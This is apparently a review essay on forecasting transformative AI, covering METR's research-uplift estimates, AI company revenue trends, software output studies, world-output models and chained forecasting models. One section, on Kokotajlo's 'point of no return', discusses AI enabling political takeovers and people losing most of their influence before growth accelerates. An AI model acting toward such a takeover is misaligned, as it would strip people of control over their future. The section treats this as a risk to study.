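In the third stage, more research has to lead to better models. If some of the recent progress came from research becoming more productive rather than from more research, the same effort produces more improvement than Davidson had assumed. Davidson rates this stage slightly stronger than before.

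Under this division, someone who accepts that progress has sped up but doubts that AI supplied the labour has to explain the extra progress in another way. If the amount of research didn't rise, each unit of research must have produced more, which strengthens the third stage. Davidson allows that a significant speed-up in hiring or experiment compute could also explain the extra progress, and Tadepalli's argument relies on this. If it is right, the report provides less evidence for an intelligence explosion, because the feedback has so far depended on a growing supply of chips.

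Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but is far from certain. Davidson is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project is.

### What forecasters had expected

Most forecasters who gave numbers expected a smaller speedup. Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast, a factor of 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance. That factor is also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

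These misses are uncertain. If the true overall speed-up were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI supplied 80% of the extra pace, AI's contribution would be a factor of 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range. METR's central estimate makes this unlikely, but the public evidence doesn't rule it out.

Anthropic had already been moving towards METR's figure. In August it told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators in that version. In late September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more when it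 released Claude Opus 5.5.

The exact number matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold at a twofold speedup. As Cotra describes it, the company crosses the threshold if progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason. Shortly before METR published its report, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

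Mowshowitz updated only slightly after METR's report because he had already concluded from the companies' statements that research was speeding up. He thinks anyone who updated a lot had misjudged the earlier evidence. This is partly fair, since Anthropic's staff had been reporting large gains for months. But METR's trial had shown how wrong such reports can be, and outsiders could not see the unreleased models that showed a continuing acceleration.

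### Ways to lengthen the record

The easiest improvement is to ask the same people the same questions at regular intervals. METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, frame the questions differently, offer finer answer options, and publish other measures that would give earlier signs of AI progress. If METR repeated its own survey every March, it could replace recollections and predictions with answers given at the time. People might still overestimate their uplift, but if they did so by a constant factor, the measured growth rate would still be right.

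Kwa would rather measure how much code researchers produce than how much faster they think they write it. When AI makes coding easier, researchers decide how much more of it is worth doing, so the amount they produce also reflects its value, provided they choose sensibly. Companies would also need to measure the code's quality and length. They would need to record how researchers divide their time as well, because a rise in coding time would mean that code is a good substitute for their other work, and a fall would mean that it is a poor one.

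Anthropic has published a graph of how many of its research and development tasks AI has automated, and to what degree. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate its trend to reach a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. The measure has a natural threshold at 100% of tasks, but it is hard to convert into uplift. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, uplift could not exceed a factor of 10. Automating half of the remaining work would raise that limit to 20 but raise the graph by only five percentage points.

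OpenAI's and Google's data on tasks from their own work give another measure. Naam also used these tasks to check METR's time horizons. The tasks include the messy requests that benchmarks leave out, but they change as staff learn what AI can do, so a company would have to keep some of them fixed to get a comparable trend.

Davidson proposes an experiment that would measure the pace of algorithmic progress without relying on opinion: a developer trains a model with new algorithms on the previous year's compute. A company could repeat this every year and also test old algorithms, which would extend the record back to before AI did much research. It could not build a similar record for labour uplift, because its researchers no longer work without AI.

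Anthropic already has better data than outsiders can see. METR examined intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress that the company will not publish. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through the assessment.

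## AI revenue, software output and economic growth

Revenue measures what customers will pay for AI, while uplift and research acceleration measure what AI does inside AI companies. Companies record revenue whether or not forecasters use it. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project made a very simple forecast by extrapolating the revenue of the frontier AI companies until it made up most of the world economy.

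### From $20 billion to $100 trillion

The group started from annual revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, and set the threshold at $100 trillion. Revenue has to grow 5,000-fold to reach that threshold, which takes ln 5,000 ÷ ln 4.1 = 6.0 years, to about the end of 2031. If revenue grew threefold a year, it would reach the threshold in 7.8 years, in autumn 2033. If it grew tenfold a year, it would get there in 3.7 years, in autumn 2029.

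The revenue threshold matters less than the growth rate. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, an Epoch AI newsletter, think a new industry earning over $10 trillion a year would already have a dramatic effect on the world. If revenue grows 4.1-fold a year, it reaches $10 trillion only 1.6 years before it reaches $100 trillion.

Todd calls revenue a favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A developer can train a model to do well on a test, but customers who pay more are probably getting something more useful. Prices are more likely to understate that value than overstate it, because competition from open models is fierce. A reader of the December forecast added that revenue has a much clearer endpoint than benchmarks or compute, since AI that does everything should earn about as much as the world produces.

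World output is an uncertain endpoint for AI revenue. It counts value added, while revenue counts all sales, including money that AI companies pass on to chip makers and power stations. If several companies could supply AI that did most of the world's work, competition might push its price close to the cost of running it, keeping revenue far below the value of the work. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, replied to the reader that time horizon has about as good a threshold as revenue, and that both are hugely uncertain. Earlier milestones, such as the automated coder, have no natural level of revenue. Lifland and colleagues added revenue to their full model in mid-2026 but gave it less weight than coding uplift.

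### Does growth slow with size?

Lifland objected mainly to drawing a straight line through the logarithm of revenue. Startups usually grow much more slowly as they get bigger, and none has grown to the size of the world economy. Someone who relied only on those precedents would conclude that transformative AI will never arrive.

For most of 2026, growth sped up instead. In data from You and Bye, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized 7.5-fold in 2026 so far. The December forecast implied about $50 billion by August, about half the actual figure. Part of that gap arose because the forecast started from $20 billion rather than $30 billion.

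You and Bye describe how this could be temporary. GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 took the company to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, more than tenfold growth, and growth then fell to threefold in 2024. Coding agents may have set off a similar burst when they became good enough to rely on, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Future growth then depends on how many similar advances remain, such as agents that can automate office work other than coding.

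Suppose revenue triples in the year after August 2026, doubles in the next, grows by half in the one after that, and then settles at 25% a year, roughly the path that You and Bye sketch for a maturing industry. It would reach nearly $1 trillion in 2029 but wouldn't reach $100 trillion until about 2050, compared with 2031 if it kept growing 4.1-fold a year. The Lindy rule gives some idea of how likely the faster path is. A trend that began in 2023 is about three years old, so it has a 38% chance of lasting the 4.9 years from August 2026 that the faster path would need. That estimate is probably too high, because the rule doesn't account for companies' tendency to slow down as they grow.

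### The slowdown of late 2026

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Quarterly growth fell sharply, from about 144% to 47%. Growth of 47% a quarter still compounds to 4.6-fold a year, slightly faster than the December forecast assumed, though far below the 35-fold implied by the second quarter's pace.

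Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Anthropic said that cheaper new models and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been 52%. A shortage of chips may explain more. Todd had doubted that Anthropic could keep up its growth of early 2026 because there was not enough computing power, and Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. If supply was the limit, the slowdown is weaker evidence about demand. But the discounts are some evidence against a supply limit, since a company that could sell all its capacity would have little reason to offer them.

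*OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% from the second quarter to the third and then stalled. Its run rate at the end of November was roughly $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) attributes at least part of the stall to GPT-6.2's poor reception.

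If OpenAI stayed at $50 billion for a quarter while Anthropic grew by another 47% from a rate of $68 billion, their combined revenue would rise by 27%, equivalent to 2.6-fold a year. That is slower than in any year since 2023. But if Anthropic kept growing at that pace, its share of the total would rise, and combined growth would climb back towards 4.6-fold a year. Two flat months at one company are too little evidence to tell whether combined growth is slowing or speeding up, especially if that company's customers have moved to Anthropic or Google.

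These revenue figures also depend on how each company calculates them, so they are less reliable than "hard to game" suggests. Forlini notes that a company may calculate its run rate by scaling up revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day to a full year, and that OpenAI declined to explain its method. When customers buy through cloud platforms, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment, while Anthropic counts the full amount. If this difference stays fixed, it would not affect either company's growth rate, but it exaggerates growth in their combined revenue as Anthropic accounts for more of it.

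### Whose revenue?

Lifland also pointed out that forecasts based on OpenAI's revenue differ from those based on the revenue of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies. Forecasts also depend on which AI company is chosen. Epoch AI's *Anthropic could surpass OpenAI* found that since each company passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. The table extends several of these growth rates to $100 trillion.

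| Revenue | Starting run rate | Yearly growth | Date it reaches $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | $65 billion, July 2026 | 10-fold | Autumn 2029 |
| Both companies | $105 billion, August 2026 | 7.5-fold | Start of 2030 |
| Both companies | $105 billion, August 2026 | 4.1-fold | Mid-2031 |
| Both companies | $105 billion, August 2026 | 3-fold | Late 2032 |
| OpenAI alone | $40 billion, August 2026 | 3.4-fold | Early 2033 |

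If both companies stay on their own straight trend lines, their combined trend can't be straight. As Todd explains, the total grows faster as the quicker company becomes a larger part of it. Todd's test was whether Anthropic would keep growing about tenfold a year once it had overtaken OpenAI and had less market share left to win. The third quarter's 4.6-fold pace suggests that it won't, although one quarter is weak evidence.

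Epoch AI had called extending these trends an aggressive way to forecast, since such high growth rates often fall as companies grow, and both companies expected slower growth in 2026. Extending them nevertheless gave the right result, with Anthropic's revenue ahead of OpenAI's by mid-2026. This tested the trends over only a few months, and they would have to hold for several more years and another thousandfold increase for revenue to reach the size of the world economy.

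Todd also suggests watching the price of computing power. If AI could do everything a remote office worker does, companies would bid up the rental price of the chips that run it towards a worker's wage, around $50 an hour in the United States. An H100, a widely used AI chip, rented for about $2 an hour in spring 2026, and Todd estimates that one can run about ten workers of GPT-5's ability. Rental prices had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but they rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. The wage gives this measure a fairly natural threshold too, but a temporary chip shortage would raise prices just as a more useful model would.

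### From code to released software

Customers can pay for AI long before it adds much to what they produce. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The study compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might also have been using AI undetected. It also matched developers on their activity over the preceding 12 weeks, so that people who adopted AI because they were starting a busy period would not distort the result.

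For developers who had adopted everything from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the increases were:

| Measure | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to weak links, which are steps that people still do at their old speed, such as reviewing the code, deciding whether it belongs in the product and preparing the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, so extra code is a very poor substitute for extra reviewing.

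A simple version of their formula shows how strong the effect is. If code and reviewing have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × reviewing⁻³)^(−1/3).

With reviewing fixed at 1, raising code from 1 to 2.8 raises output to 1.24, and unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption, but with any weights the gain has a ceiling as long as people review at the same speed. If AI also made reviewing 2.8 times as productive, output would rise to 2.8.

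This makes it risky to forecast software output from the amount of code written. A forecaster who extended the trend in commits would expect far too much software today, but one who assumed that releases will always rise a sixth as much as commits would miss the jump when AI takes over the later stages.

Even release counts may overstate the benefit. Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study excludes software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could lie, and measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

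### The search for faster discovery

If AI speeds up research, discoveries should come faster. In METR's August 2026 note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected public records of discoveries and checked whether the pace of discovery increased around January 2026. They counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI, so they didn't have to judge each announcement.

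Reported software vulnerabilities have risen sharply. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. The file-transfer program cURL had 9 in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited rose much less. One database recorded 10% more of these in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while reported vulnerabilities grew by 45%. Exploitation can lag discovery by months or years, and many of the new finds may be minor. Most of the cURL vulnerabilities marked as found by AI were of low severity.

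METR found that progress in mathematics is probably accelerating, but that the acceleration is hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July. Solutions to famous problems are a better sign of value, but by August AI had helped to settle only three problems from five well-known lists.

The search for better algorithms is the part most relevant to forecasts of AI progress, and METR saw no clear acceleration in any of seven records of it. For example, the chess program Stockfish has steadily gained about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware since 2013. AI has contributed to two of the records, both for training small neural networks quickly, but its contributions were not unusually large.

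This seems to conflict with METR's later finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. The two are compatible if AI companies keep their best algorithms secret, which METR thinks plausible. Companies have also spent far more on using AI to look for vulnerabilities than on using it to improve a chess program. Some of the records are unlikely to show a change yet, because they are updated so rarely. For example, one commercial solver's speed is reported only once a year. Still, if AI were equally good at every kind of optimisation, volunteers who tinker nightly using public models should have produced a visible change in at least one of the records.

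The number of published papers is a poor measure of discovery. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined papers up to June and found that their number had grown fastest in AI. The papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and mathematical theorems had no fewer errors. Brand tentatively concludes that the largest effect of language models on open academic science so far may be more research about language models.

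### Twelve thousand years of world output

World output has by far the longest record of any variable forecasters use, and it is also the outcome some of them want to predict. It still isn't an ideal variable, because forecasters need to know what curve it follows, and the length of the record leads them to disagree about that.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used estimates going back to 10,000 BCE, when about 4 million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each. Over that whole period, growth has tended to speed up as the economy got larger. The best-fitting curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047. On Roodman's figures, output is $500 trillion ten years before that date and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, 61 times as much. That makes output roughly proportional to

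1/(2047 − *t*)^1.8,

where *t* is the year. The growth rate is then about 1.8 divided by the years remaining: 1.8% a year a century before the end, and 18% a decade before.

Roodman added random shocks to allow for events such as plagues and wars. The median date at which projected output becomes infinite stayed at 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. That range doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong, and Roodman's backtest suggests that it is. Compared with predictions from the model fitted only to earlier data, output was surprisingly high in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and surprisingly low at all four data points since 1990. On the smooth curve, output grows about 2.5-fold between 2000 and 2019, but actual output only doubled.

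An older forecast of the same kind has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

One explanation for the slowdown is that a feedback loop broke. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then richer families began to have fewer children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this can explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, even though world output accelerated over the previous ten thousand years. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, Davidson notes that the same theories predict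 accelerating growth whenever more output leads to more researchers. AI could restore the loop if companies spent their extra output on chips that did research.

Extending the last 150 years of data gives steady growth and no transformation, while extending the last 12,000 years gives a 50% chance of growth above 30% a year by 2043. The choice between them depends on whether AI will be able to replace human researchers, which is what the forecaster wanted to find out. Roodman reads the projection of infinite output as a sign that the economy is unstable over the long run, not as a literal forecast, and thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another growth explosion.

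### AI in the productivity figures

The recent data are of little help. US output per hour of work grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annual rate of 3.6% for the third quarter alone, so the other three quarters must have averaged about 1.6%. A forecaster who looked only at the latest quarter would see a boom, but growth might fall back in the next release.

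Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on overall productivity still looks small, and that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. They did most of that analysis in June. The signs are stronger in the information sector, which uses AI most. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows productivity there growing much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole.

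Total output has also risen faster, but partly because companies are buying equipment for AI. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4% rate. Building a data centre adds to output even if the AI it runs never proves useful.

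By a rough calculation, AI would appear late in world output even if its revenue kept tripling every year. The whole generative AI market is about a thousandth of the world economy, by one estimate (You and Bye). If all of its growth were a net addition, it would add 0.2% of today's world output in the first year, 0.6% in the second, 1.8% in the third and 5.4% in the fourth. The additions in the first two years would be indistinguishable from normal fluctuations. The effect would become unmistakable in the third or fourth year, when AI revenue would be two or three years from matching the whole of today's world economy.

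### Could the decisive events come first?

Kokotajlo thinks faster growth could show up in the figures even later. On this view, the date that matters for reducing the risk from AI is the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their influence over how things turn out. Advances in AI would lead to both that point and faster growth, each after its own delay. Kokotajlo compares predicting AI from economic growth to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperature.

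The delay might be longer for growth for several reasons. Speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established companies, whereas wars and political takeovers can be over sooner. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but one copy might be enough to advise a political faction. Regulation could hold AI back in most industries, or governments could keep the best systems for themselves.

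Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output still followed its ancient trend and didn't really pick up until about 1850. He concedes that the analogy is far from perfect and that growth might well come first. The argument holds as long as the two dates could be years apart in either direction.

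Paul Christiano, who proposed measuring takeoff by the growth of world output, was not convinced. According to Kokotajlo, the reply was that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Companies could then use a new model to speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one appears. In that case, output would accelerate before AI was capable of taking over.

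Revenue in 2026 supports part of this reply. Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in three months, which shows that customers can adopt a useful model very quickly. Software releases and productivity have responded much more slowly, as Kokotajlo would expect. They also have less and less time to catch up between models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and the much more capable Mythos Preview two months after that.

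## Models that link compute, capability and research speed

A forecaster needs only a trend and a threshold to extrapolate revenue or time horizon. A chained forecast extrapolates one variable, such as a company's supply of chips, and converts it to the outcome through one or more links. The AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's full model, is a long chain with 33 parameters by METR's count. It is also a loop, because better AI speeds up the research that leads to better AI.

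### The AI Futures Model link by link

The December 2025 version starts with projections of how many chips and researchers the leading AI company will have. It divides the computing power in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. The model's main measure of capability is effective compute, and its term for the gain from better algorithms is software efficiency.

The group next estimates how much effective compute an automated coder needs. To do this, it estimates the leading company's effective compute when each AI on METR's chart came out, then plots time horizon against effective compute instead of time. It extends the curve to the time horizon it thinks an automated coder would have. The curve can steepen, because one parameter sets whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last.

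AI does part of the coding before then. The share of coding tasks it can do follows an S-curve in effective compute. The group adjusts this curve to match its estimate of present coding uplift and to reach 100% at the automated coder. Faster coding allows more experiments, but the gain shrinks twice on the way. Coders working in parallel get in one another's way, so the model takes roughly the square root of their combined labour. Experiments also need chips, so the model combines labour and compute in a formula like this one:

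experiments = (½ × compute^(−0.155) + ½ × labour^(−0.155))^(−1/0.155).

The equal weights are only for illustration. In the group's median case, coding uplift is 32 when the automated coder arrives, and the square root of 32 is 5.7. If the company has no more chips than before, the formula then gives 2.2 times as many experiments. Unlimited coding labour would give nearly 90 times as many. The group is very unsure about this limit, and its 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2 to 201.

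The model then multiplies the number of experiments by research taste, the group's name for the judgement that goes into choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It assumes that the best researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median one. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers with the worst taste first. The result is research effort, which improves software efficiency, *S*:

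growth rate of *S* ∝ research effort ÷ *S*^*β*,

where *β* measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. Higher software efficiency raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

| Link | What sets it |
|---|---|
| Chips and staff over time | Data up to now, then judgement about when growth slows |
| Training compute and software efficiency → effective compute | Data, though estimates of software progress differ widely |
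| Effective compute → time horizon | Data for the past slope, judgement about whether the curve steepens |
| Time horizon → automated coder | Judgement |
| Automated coding → more experiments | Analogy with economists' models of production, plus guesses about what researchers could do with far more labour or compute |
| Effective compute → research taste | Analogy with how quickly AI has passed through the human range at other tasks |
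| Research effort → software efficiency | Analogy with economists' models of innovation, plus data on the present rate of progress |

The date of the automated coder depends most on the third and fourth links, which rely heavily on judgement. METR found that the parameter for how fast the time horizon curve steepens could move the date from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, replacing the steepening curve with a plain exponential delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If the horizon doubles every four months, as it has recently, even the exponential gives 2030.

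After the automated coder, research taste matters most. Suppose AI does all the research, the supply of chips stays fixed, and each doubling of effective compute multiplies research taste by 2^*m*. Then *S* grows at a rate proportional to *S*^(*m*−*β*), so progress speeds up if *m* is greater than *β* and slows down if it is smaller. In the group's median case, each doubling of research effort takes 20% longer than the one before, which implies *m* = 0.79*β*. For progress to hold a steady pace, *m* would have to be about a quarter larger. It is at least *β* in 38% of the simulations. In the group's previous model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last, so ten doublings took about 3 times as long as the first, compared with 26 times in the new median case.

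### Five years later, then earlier again

That previous model accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario. It predicted the superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder. With Lifland's median parameter values, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one December 2031. The group broke the five years down by cause:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
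| The company's compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizon | 1 year |

About three of the five years came from changing how the links work. New data contributed much less. In the clearest example, 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old model predicted, which accounts for 0.6 years.

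The two-year item includes a mistake about diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled research effort, software progress stayed twice as fast. But because ideas get harder to find, growth should fall back towards its old rate. If research effort was already doubling every year, a one-off doubling puts the company one year ahead of where it would have been, and that lead never grows. In the old model, the lead grew by another year every year. The old model also overestimated how much AI would help before it reached the level of a superhuman coder. A bug caused about half of that overestimate, and the rest came from a more optimistic interpolation between present AI and the superhuman coder.

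The new model put the automated coder in late 2030, but Lifland moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2085. It extends so late partly because, in the model, chips and staff grow more slowly in later years, so each further step takes longer. When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow the uncertainty, the AI Futures Project replied that on average it should, but that evidence for a later date could widen it because of this slowdown.

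The next revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), went the other way. It moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time the change came mostly from new data. METR had published a new version of its time horizons, and newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend, so Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

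Kokotajlo changed two settings. He shortened each doubling by 1.5 months, which saves 16 months over the 11 doublings from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours. He also lowered the threshold from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. His median moved by roughly a year and a half, somewhat less than the two savings combined, as one would expect if later doublings are shorter.

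In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project changed the chain itself, adding coding uplift and revenue as alternative ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The group found that the leading developer's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index was rising by 15 points a year, which would imply tenfold annual growth, but the group expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold, so this link rests partly on judgement as well as data. The group also began to simulate training runs, since better algorithms don't improve a model until the company trains one with them. This change made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

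By November 2026, the group's forecasters all expected a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than the superhuman coder, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The old model's date for the superhuman coder now looks more accurate than the new model's. The largest change in the December revision was to assume a weaker effect of AI on research in the years before coding is fully automated, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this effect is already strong. The old model nevertheless had a bug and left out experiment compute and diminishing returns, and some of its errors probably cancelled out. A more careful chain can therefore give a worse date if it corrects only the errors in one direction and leaves a large error in the other.

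### Davidson's model and GATE

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy extended Cotra's biological anchors model to include AI's effect on AI progress. It models how long it will take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. Davidson guessed that the second kind of AI needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible. He relied on judgement for the central guess, with weak evidence from biology and machine learning.

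Davidson expected human investment alone to increase effective compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, slowing to 0.4 once the largest training run could no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5 a year, an increase of four orders of magnitude would take eight years. Modelling human investment in more detail lengthened the estimate to 12 years. The estimate then fell to five years when the model let AI speed up software and hardware research and enlarge the economy that pays for that research.

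When Davidson ran the model with many combinations of parameters, the median fell to three years. One reason was that the gap between 20% and 100% can't be large if AI is easy to build. For example, if fully capable AI needs only 100 times as much effective compute as the largest existing training run, the gap can't be 10,000-fold. The other reason was that AI might automate AI research sooner than the rest of the economy.

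With Cotra's distribution for the training requirement, Davidson's model gives a median date of 2043, ten years earlier than the biological anchors model. Part of the difference comes from AI feedback, and the rest comes from assuming a higher ceiling on spending and assuming that companies can use large amounts of compute to run AI that isn't yet fully capable.

Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed. The AI Futures Project says that Davidson's chosen settings originally gave a date of 2040, and that updated inputs bring it to the late 2020s or early 2030s. John Crox's update gave 2030, which is within that range. So correcting the inputs moved the date about as much as all the extra links had. The links mattered more in the December revision of the AI Futures Model, but there the group was correcting errors in the links.

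GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, also takes its training requirement from the biological anchors and includes AI's help with research. It also models AI's effects on the wider economy, which can pay for more AI. Its median parameters give a date of 2034. The AI Futures Model leaves out this economic feedback, so Lifland adjusts for it manually when forecasting how fast AI will improve after the automated coder.

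### Time horizon when compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues built a much shorter chain to answer a narrower question: how much later will long time horizons arrive if companies can't keep buying chips at the present rate? Time horizon, *Y*, depends on training compute, *C*, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, *A*. Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute *E*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*), and d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*.

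The second equation says that the yearly percentage growth of *A* is proportional to *E*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. If this growth is to stay constant, *A*^*β* has to grow as fast as *E*^*λ*, so *A* grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as *E* on a log scale. If training and experiment compute both grow at rate *g*, effective compute therefore grows at (1 + *λ*/*β*)*g*. Finally, let *ε* be the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

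growth of time horizon = *ε* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*.

From 2019 to 2025, time horizon and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate, so *ε* must have been roughly constant too. If *ε* stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon.

To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same. A single value of *ε*, about 0.45, fitted both families fairly well over four orders of magnitude of compute. At that value, ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. They inferred the time horizons of most of the models from other benchmarks, and the curve flattened a little at the top. They therefore consider the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

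They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI with a 50% chance of completing month-long tasks then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on a straight extrapolation. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the growth rate halves, each remaining doubling takes 14 months instead of 7, so a milestone six doublings away arrives three and a half years later. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about two and a half doublings behind its 50% horizon, which would add nearly a year and a half to the delay.

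The equations contain no term for AI doing research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not labour, limits the search for better algorithms, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. They say the forecast applies only until such a feedback loop begins. Adding human researchers changes little. If compute growth halves and hiring continues, time horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI labour could grow much faster than a company's staff.

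Events since then don't fit the proportional rule very well. The doubling time of the horizon has fallen from about seven months to about four. Under the rule, compute growth would have had to rise from fourfold a year to elevenfold, but Epoch AI estimates about fivefold for the largest language models. Faster growth in experiment compute may explain part of the gap. Reinforcement learning is another likely cause, since it changed what companies got from their compute, and AI's help with research may also have contributed. The seven-year delay is therefore a poor central forecast, but it is still a warning about what slower chip growth could do if AI doesn't make up for it.

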